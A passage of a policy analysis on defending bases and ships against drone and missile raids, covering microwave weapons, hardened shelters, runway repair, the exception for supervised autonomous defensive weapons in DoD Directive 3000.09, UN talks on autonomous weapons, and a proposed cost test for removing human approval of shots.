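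Microwave weapons damage the electronics of every small drone in the beam, and Pettyjohn and Campbell consider them the only effective way to stop a swarm all at once. A weapon that reaches 2 km has about a minute to hit small drones flying at 30 meters a second. The crew could approve firing on the whole swarm with a single decision before the drones came within range. The operator would mainly check what else would be in the beam, because the weapon can also damage friendly electronics.

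Because microwave weapons have a short reach, a large air base would need several of them, and if one failed, the drones would be too close for anything else to stop. China will probably harden some of its drones against microwaves, and missiles that home in on radio emissions could attack the weapons. Microwave weapons therefore belong in the innermost layer, behind other weapons that thin out the attack.

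By September 2025, the Pentagon had spent billions of dollars over decades on next-generation defenses of this kind, but none had entered full-scale production. Pettyjohn and Campbell, writing that month, judged lasers too immature to field widely and warned that the Pentagon tests electromagnetic weapons unrealistically.

Cheaper weapons already in service could add a layer sooner. A destroyer carries about 600 shells for its 5-inch gun and fires 16 to 20 a minute, so it could keep shooting at drones for at least half an hour. The Navy also planned to put Coyote and Roadrunner interceptor drones on destroyers. These can circle overhead and attack hostile drones automatically. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that this may leave a ship's weapons officer with fewer decisions to make. If so, the Navy would be adding a layer and reducing human approval at the same time.

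### Shelters, dispersal, decoys and repair

Passive defense reduces the damage from drones that get through. It works without anyone's consent, and it keeps working after the launchers are empty.

Shelters are the most straightforward passive defense. A concrete aircraft shelter protects against blast and fragments, and a small drone can't reach the aircraft inside. According to *Concrete Sky*, a Hudson Institute study by Walton and Shugart, China has more than 650 hardened shelters and almost 2,000 lighter ones at airfields within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait. Since the early 2010s, the United States has added two hardened shelters and 41 lighter ones in the same area, excluding South Korea. During the Vietnam War, by contrast, the Air Force built 373 hardened shelters in about three years after rockets and mortars had destroyed parked aircraft, and found them effective, according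 to Walton.

Walton and Shugart put the price of a hardened shelter at about $30 million and the price of a B-21 bomber at more than $600 million. The shelter pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the bomber by five percentage points over its lifetime. The same money would buy fewer than eight Patriot interceptors, which a crew could fire in one night. Walton and Shugart also quote RAND analysts who consider robust passive defenses the most cost-effective way to make air bases more resilient.

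Shelters help most against the attack that is hardest for the skeptics to answer, a swarm of small drones released from trucks near an airfield. A crew with 38 seconds to react may need automatic guns to save aircraft parked in the open. If the aircraft are behind concrete doors, the crew can miss most of the drones without serious losses. Pettyjohn and Campbell point to Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web, in which small drones badly damaged large, expensive and undefended Russian weapons.

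Shelters also lower the cost of requiring human approval. Suppose that requiring approval lets two more drones through in a raid, and each has an even chance of doing $10 million of damage, for an expected cost of $10 million. Suppose automatic firing raises the chance of shooting down an $80 million friendly jet by five percentage points, for an expected cost of $4 million, not counting the pilot's life. On these numbers, the commander should remove approval. If shelters cut the damage from each hit to $1 million, the expected cost of requiring approval falls to $1 million, and the commander should keep it.

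Decoys and empty shelters make the attacker waste weapons. If 12 fighters hide among 36 identical shelters, a drone that hits one at random has a one in three chance of finding a fighter. Ukraine uses wooden decoys extensively to draw expensive Russian munitions. As sensors improve, a convincing decoy also has to give off the right heat, radar and radio signals, which makes it more expensive.

Nets and cages are the cheapest kind of protection. They can stop a small drone before it explodes against its target, and troops on both sides in Ukraine use them. They do little against bombs dropped from above or weapons with a timed fuse.

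Dispersal means spreading forces out and moving them often, so that one hit destroys less and the attacker's information goes out of date. But it slows operations, complicates supply and, as the Mindanao teams found, thins out the active defenses.

### Runways and repair

A shelter protects an aircraft but doesn't guarantee that it can take off. In an older attack scenario in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a missile strike destroys three-quarters of the aircraft parked in the open and severely damages the rest. The aircraft in hardened shelters are unharmed, but debris and more than 2,500 unexploded bomblets trap them there, and cruise missiles then target them.

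The Stimson Center's *Cratering Effects* (2024) models this problem for a war with China. Fighters need an undamaged strip 5,000 feet long and 50 feet wide, and tankers need one 7,000 feet long and 147 feet wide. At the Marine Corps air station at Futenma, on Okinawa, one well-placed line of craters across the runway would stop tankers, and a second line across the parallel taxiway would stop fighters too. In the model, the attacks use up American and Japanese interceptors within 24 hours, and the runways stay closed for the following times.

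| Location of U.S. bases | Closed to fighters | Closed to tankers |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | at least 280 hours (11.7 days) | at least 800 hours (33.3 days) |
| Guam and other Pacific islands | at least 40 hours (1.7 days) | at least 96 hours (4 days) |

Repair is a form of passive defense because it forces the attacker to strike again. In the model, repairing a runway takes eight hours and China attacks again as soon as the work is done, so closing a runway for 280 hours takes about 35 attacks. If repairs took four hours, the same 35 attacks would close it for only about 140 hours. A standard Air Force repair team can fill 18 small craters or two large ones in about six and a half hours, but it first has to assess the damage and clear the unexploded bomblets.

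The closure times depend on assumptions that favor China, including that it always knows which runways are open. When the researchers assumed Chinese missiles were less reliable and less accurate, the shortest closures fell by up to 40 percent. But even with faster repairs, better missile defense and more airfields, tankers in the model couldn't use the runways for at least the first several days. The Stimson Center therefore recommends drones and other aircraft that don't need runways, along with hardened storage for fuel and repair kits.

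These results concern ballistic and cruise missiles that scatter bomblets designed to break up concrete. A Shahed usually carries a single, fairly small warhead that isn't designed to crater a runway, so it is probably much less dangerous to a runway than to an unprotected aircraft or fuel tank. Hardening and repair therefore work better against drones than against China's missile force. Automatic firing would not solve the missile problem either, because the defenders in the model run out of interceptors on the first day.

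### Where passive defense runs out

*Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense* (Weiner and Rocklin, 1994) distinguishes targets such as cities, where the defender can let almost nothing through, from groups of military targets such as missile silos, where the defender can let more missiles through to keep the cost down. Passive defense works best for the second kind. An air force can lose three of 40 dispersed aircraft and keep flying. A city can build bomb shelters for its people, but it can't move its apartment blocks or put them under concrete.

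Passive defense can protect only parts of a power plant. Ukraine has surrounded some of its large transformers with gabions (wire baskets filled with stone) and put concrete structures over others. Transformers are compact enough for this, but boiler houses, turbine halls and cooling towers are too large, and engineers can't move them when an attack is coming. Power plants therefore still need interceptors, and the interceptor crews still need time to approve the shots.

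A ship can move but cannot take shelter. Electronic decoys help, but against supersonic missiles a ship depends mainly on its weapons. The case for automatic firing is therefore strongest where passive defense helps least.

People on a base can take shelter in seconds or minutes, but only if someone warns them, and nobody did at Port Shuaiba. Better radar gives crews more time to approve interceptions and everyone else more time to reach a bunker.

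More layers also need more radars, launchers and crews. If each operator's seat takes three soldiers to staff, a base with a separate operator for each of three layers needs nine, plus the people who maintain the equipment. The layers must work together, too. On the night of Iran's April 2024 attack, according to FPRI, the American services used different terms, some measured distance in kilometers and others in nautical miles, and they had no common way to share data. After the fighter crews had fired all their own missiles, they had to control the next layer of the defense, and one crew member described them as "exhausted" by then.

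## Consequences for rules, crews and budgets

Skeptics argue that most defenses run short of interceptors, radar coverage or trained people before their crews run out of time to approve shots. If they are right, American policy on autonomous weapons would need to be reviewed, because it uses saturation to justify less strict rules for some of these weapons.

### The exception in Directive 3000.09

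The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and deciding when to switch a weapon on can count as exercising that judgment. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defense outlet, attributes confusion about the policy to talk of humans "in" or "on" the loop, which suggests a constant oversight that even conventional weapons don't have.

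Most autonomous weapons do need a senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon can skip this review if it meets four conditions:

- an operator supervises it and can stop it;
- it engages equipment ("materiel") and doesn't target people;
- it provides local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks";
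- it protects an installation with people on it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard.

The service still has to test the weapon realistically, get a legal review and train the operators. Pentagon purchasing rules must also require a record that the weapon qualifies, made before development and again before fielding. A regional commander who wants to use it in some other way needs the senior officials' approval.

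The exception has grown since 2012, when the Department of Defense limited it to manned installations and weapons aboard manned platforms. The 2023 text adds "networked" defense, in which the weapon can be away from the base it protects. This matters because an interceptor with a 100 km range covers far more friendly air traffic than a ship's gun does. The defense still has to be "local", but the directive's glossary doesn't define the word. Another new clause exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with no reference to time-critical or saturation attacks.

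In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine. Trump wanted AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" but gave no instruction about the exception for defensive weapons.

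A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a revision that shortens testing or limits human judgment. The questions his office published include how the new directive will prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon has studied adversaries' efforts to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons so that host countries withdraw basing and overflight rights. Losing a base that way could cost more than the aircraft shot down by mistake.

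### Whether saturation is reason enough

The directive treats "time-critical" and "saturation" as alternatives, so either is enough to permit automatic firing, and its glossary defines neither. A short engagement window is the better reason to remove human approval. In the worked raid, 60 drones attack a base that has a 12-mile radar and 16 interceptors. This is saturation by any definition, yet automatic firing stops eight drones, the same number as a single operator. One supersonic missile is not a saturation attack, but it can leave a ship's crew 14 seconds, less than the 20 seconds that approval takes.

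Dropping "saturation" would go too far, though. If the same base has 60 cheap interceptors, one operator stops 17 drones while an automatic weapon stops 30, even though each drone leaves almost six minutes to respond. No single approval is rushed, but there are too many for one operator.

A better condition would be that the crew can't approve, within the window, all the engagements that its interceptors and fire channels would allow. This covers both a lone missile and a large raid against a well-stocked base, but not a base whose launchers run empty before the crew runs out of time to approve engagements. The service could also measure whether this condition is met, whereas the present wording requires only a statement of intended use.

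The definitions also affect advance approval, one of the skeptics' ways to save time. Under the glossary, "a general class of targets" doesn't count as a specific group that a person can select. One consent for five tracks on a screen still qualifies, but a commander who approves in advance the interception of anything that flies toward the base below a certain height and speed has probably approved a class. The weapon would then be autonomous under the directive and would need either the exception or the senior review. Skeptics who want to tighten the exception would probably restrict advance approval too.

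### Defensive weapons in the UN talks

States are also trying to agree on rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its review conference in Geneva ended early on November 21, 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that, and one objection can block a proposal because the convention works by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

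Neither account mentions an exemption for air defense, and the experts have not yet written the text. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026), the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference said the mandate would help determine which weapons to ban and which to permit under regulation.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Under such rules, a supervised gun that shoots down missiles would probably be legal but restricted. A defensive purpose alone wouldn't make a weapon legal, because defensive weapons can be unpredictable too, as Patriot was in 2003.

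A state that wants defensive weapons left out of the rules altogether can argue that they target munitions and that hesitation gets people killed, but the same hardware can often also be used to attack. An interceptor drone that circles a ship and attacks drones by itself might attack crewed aircraft if someone changed its target list. The American exception handles this by depending on how a force intends to use the weapon, and a treaty could do the same, with limits on targets, place and supervision.

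The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol. The Ukrainian government evidently doesn't expect such rules to cripple its air defense, though it may be counting on an exemption.

### Interceptors, shelters, software and soldiers

Against ballistic missiles, the skeptical diagnosis supports the Pentagon's existing budget request. The 3,203 Patriot interceptors in the fiscal 2027 request would cost about $12.5 billion at $3.9 million each. The same sum would build about 415 hardened aircraft shelters at $30 million each. Shelters can't protect a port or a city, so they can't replace the Patriots. But if the supply of interceptors is what limits the defense, moving a twentieth of that money to shelters would build about 20, which would protect aircraft after the launchers are empty.

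Automated command is harder to price. On September 30 Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the office in charge will recommend how to shift investment, while the services keep most of the purchasing money. The article gives no dollar amounts. The Senate's defense bill would create a similar command with its own budget line. If the final law keeps that line, the command's cost would be easier to compare with the cost of interceptors.

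Much of the money for autonomy may have little to do with automatic firing at drones. According to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), the Army wants to field autonomous systems including artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and scouting systems by fiscal 2028. It also named six types of unit to receive autonomous systems. Neither list names air defense, although "fires", the Army's word for artillery, rockets and missiles, may include it. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the new command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange". The skeptics have the same concern about money, and a command can pursue that goal with cheap interceptors while a person still approves interceptions.

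At the $150,000 a year assumed earlier for each soldier, a tenth of one percent of the $95 billion munitions request would pay for more than 600 soldiers, enough to staff about 210 extra seats around the clock. The Army has ordered that drone and robotics specialists be added to all applicable units. These specialists could fly interceptor drones or, if commanders let them approve shots, staff air defense consoles.

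Automation also needs staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the 10 didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorized positions. Ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage, but the need for monitoring offsets some of what a base saves by replacing an operator with software.

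Paperwork may be a more immediate problem than money or software. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth blamed delays in fielding drone defenses on permission to connect equipment to networks, access to radio spectrum, safety reviews and legal reviews. The list doesn't include an operator's consent to a shot. This helps the skeptics only a little, because the memo is about fielding equipment. The memo could matter more for bases like Tower 22, where the Army refused requests for a launcher and a better radar. The Pentagon now requires any such denial to be sent, with written reasons, to its counter-drone task force, according to the department's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

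### A test for requests to drop approval

The record that the directive already calls for would be a natural place to require evidence. A service or base that wants supervised automatic mode would have to show:

1. the engagement window for the attack it expects, using the radar's measured range against low-flying targets;
2. the approval time and approval rate of its own crews, measured in drills that include friendly tracks;
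3. the interceptors and fire channels available in that window;
4. what another radar, operator or shelter would achieve for the same money.

The table applies this to the example raid of 60 drones on the base with a 4-mile radar, four fire channels, one operator and 60 cheap interceptors at $35,000 each. The operator figures include the 2 seconds of coordination assumed earlier.

| Change | Cost | Drones stopped |
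|---|---|---|
| None | none | 4 |
| 38 more interceptors | $1.3 million | 4 |
| One more operator | $450,000 a year | 8 |
| Three more operators | $1.35 million a year | 12 |
| Approving drones in groups of five | software, training | 10–12 |
| Supervised automatic mode | software, testing, training | 12 |
| 12-mile radar | the radar | 17 |
| 12-mile radar and one more operator | the radar, $450,000 a year | 30 |
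| 12-mile radar and supervised automatic mode | the radar, software, testing, training | 30 |

This base should turn down the request if it can get the longer-range radar and a second operator. Automatic firing stops eight more drones than the crew does now, and group approval achieves most or all of that gain. The radar adds 13 interceptions even without a second operator. But if the radar is years away and the Army can't spare the soldiers, automatic mode is a reasonable choice, at least when no friendly aircraft are around.

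The 40 small drones released from trucks 1.5 km from an airfield produce the opposite result. Three guns firing automatically for 38 seconds could stop 36 of them. If one operator's consent covers the whole swarm but takes 20 seconds, the guns have time to stop 18. If each drone needs its own approval, even at 6 seconds apiece, the 2 seconds of coordination per drone would keep the total below 19, however many operators there are. A longer-range radar would not give more time, because the drones weren't in the air any earlier. Here the request passes unless shelters can protect the aircraft.

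Shelters need a separate comparison because they stop no drones. In the earlier example, they reduced the expected cost of requiring approval by $9 million per raid. If two shelters were enough to do that, their $60 million cost would pay off after seven raids. A base that expects one raid a year shouldn't build them for that saving alone, though protecting a $600 million bomber may justify them anyway.

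Approval times are the hardest part of the test to measure accurately. A crew that wants automatic mode has an incentive to respond slowly in the drill, and a contractor selling that mode may test the crew on a poor display. The evaluators should therefore use trained operators and the best available display.

### Preparing before raids get larger

Supporters of automation can accept these figures and still object that they describe only today's raids. Software takes years to build and test, and crews need time to learn it. If the Pentagon waits until a raid requires more interceptions than its crews can approve, the software will come too late to stop that raid. The Pentagon's plan to buy cheap interceptors strengthens this objection.

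In April 2026 the US military revised its guidance on choosing targets to say that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The guidance covers targeting in general, where a mistake can kill civilians on the ground, so it is a weaker precedent for air defense than it first appears.

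Skeptics can reply that the Pentagon can build and test an automatic mode without making it the default. Under the directive, a weapon with both modes counts as autonomous, so it needs the exception or the senior review even if crews normally leave the automatic mode off. Building and testing can therefore start now under existing rules.

Much of the testing doesn't require the weapon to fire. A base can run the automatic software on live radar data with the launchers physically disconnected, and log every target it would have engaged. After a few months, the crew can compare the log with its own decisions and flight schedules. The comparison would show how often the software picks false tracks or friendly aircraft, a figure nobody has published for these weapons. The log can't show how the software would handle a raid unlike any the base has seen, so the crews would also need simulated attacks.

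A mode that crews rarely use has its own dangers. Confusion about the setting contributed to the Patriot shootdown of the F-18. Crews would need to practice switching into automatic mode and back, with a display that clearly shows the current setting. The commander could also limit each use to a marked zone and, say, 10 minutes, after which the weapon would again require approval. The directive already requires weapons to finish their engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop and ask the operator.
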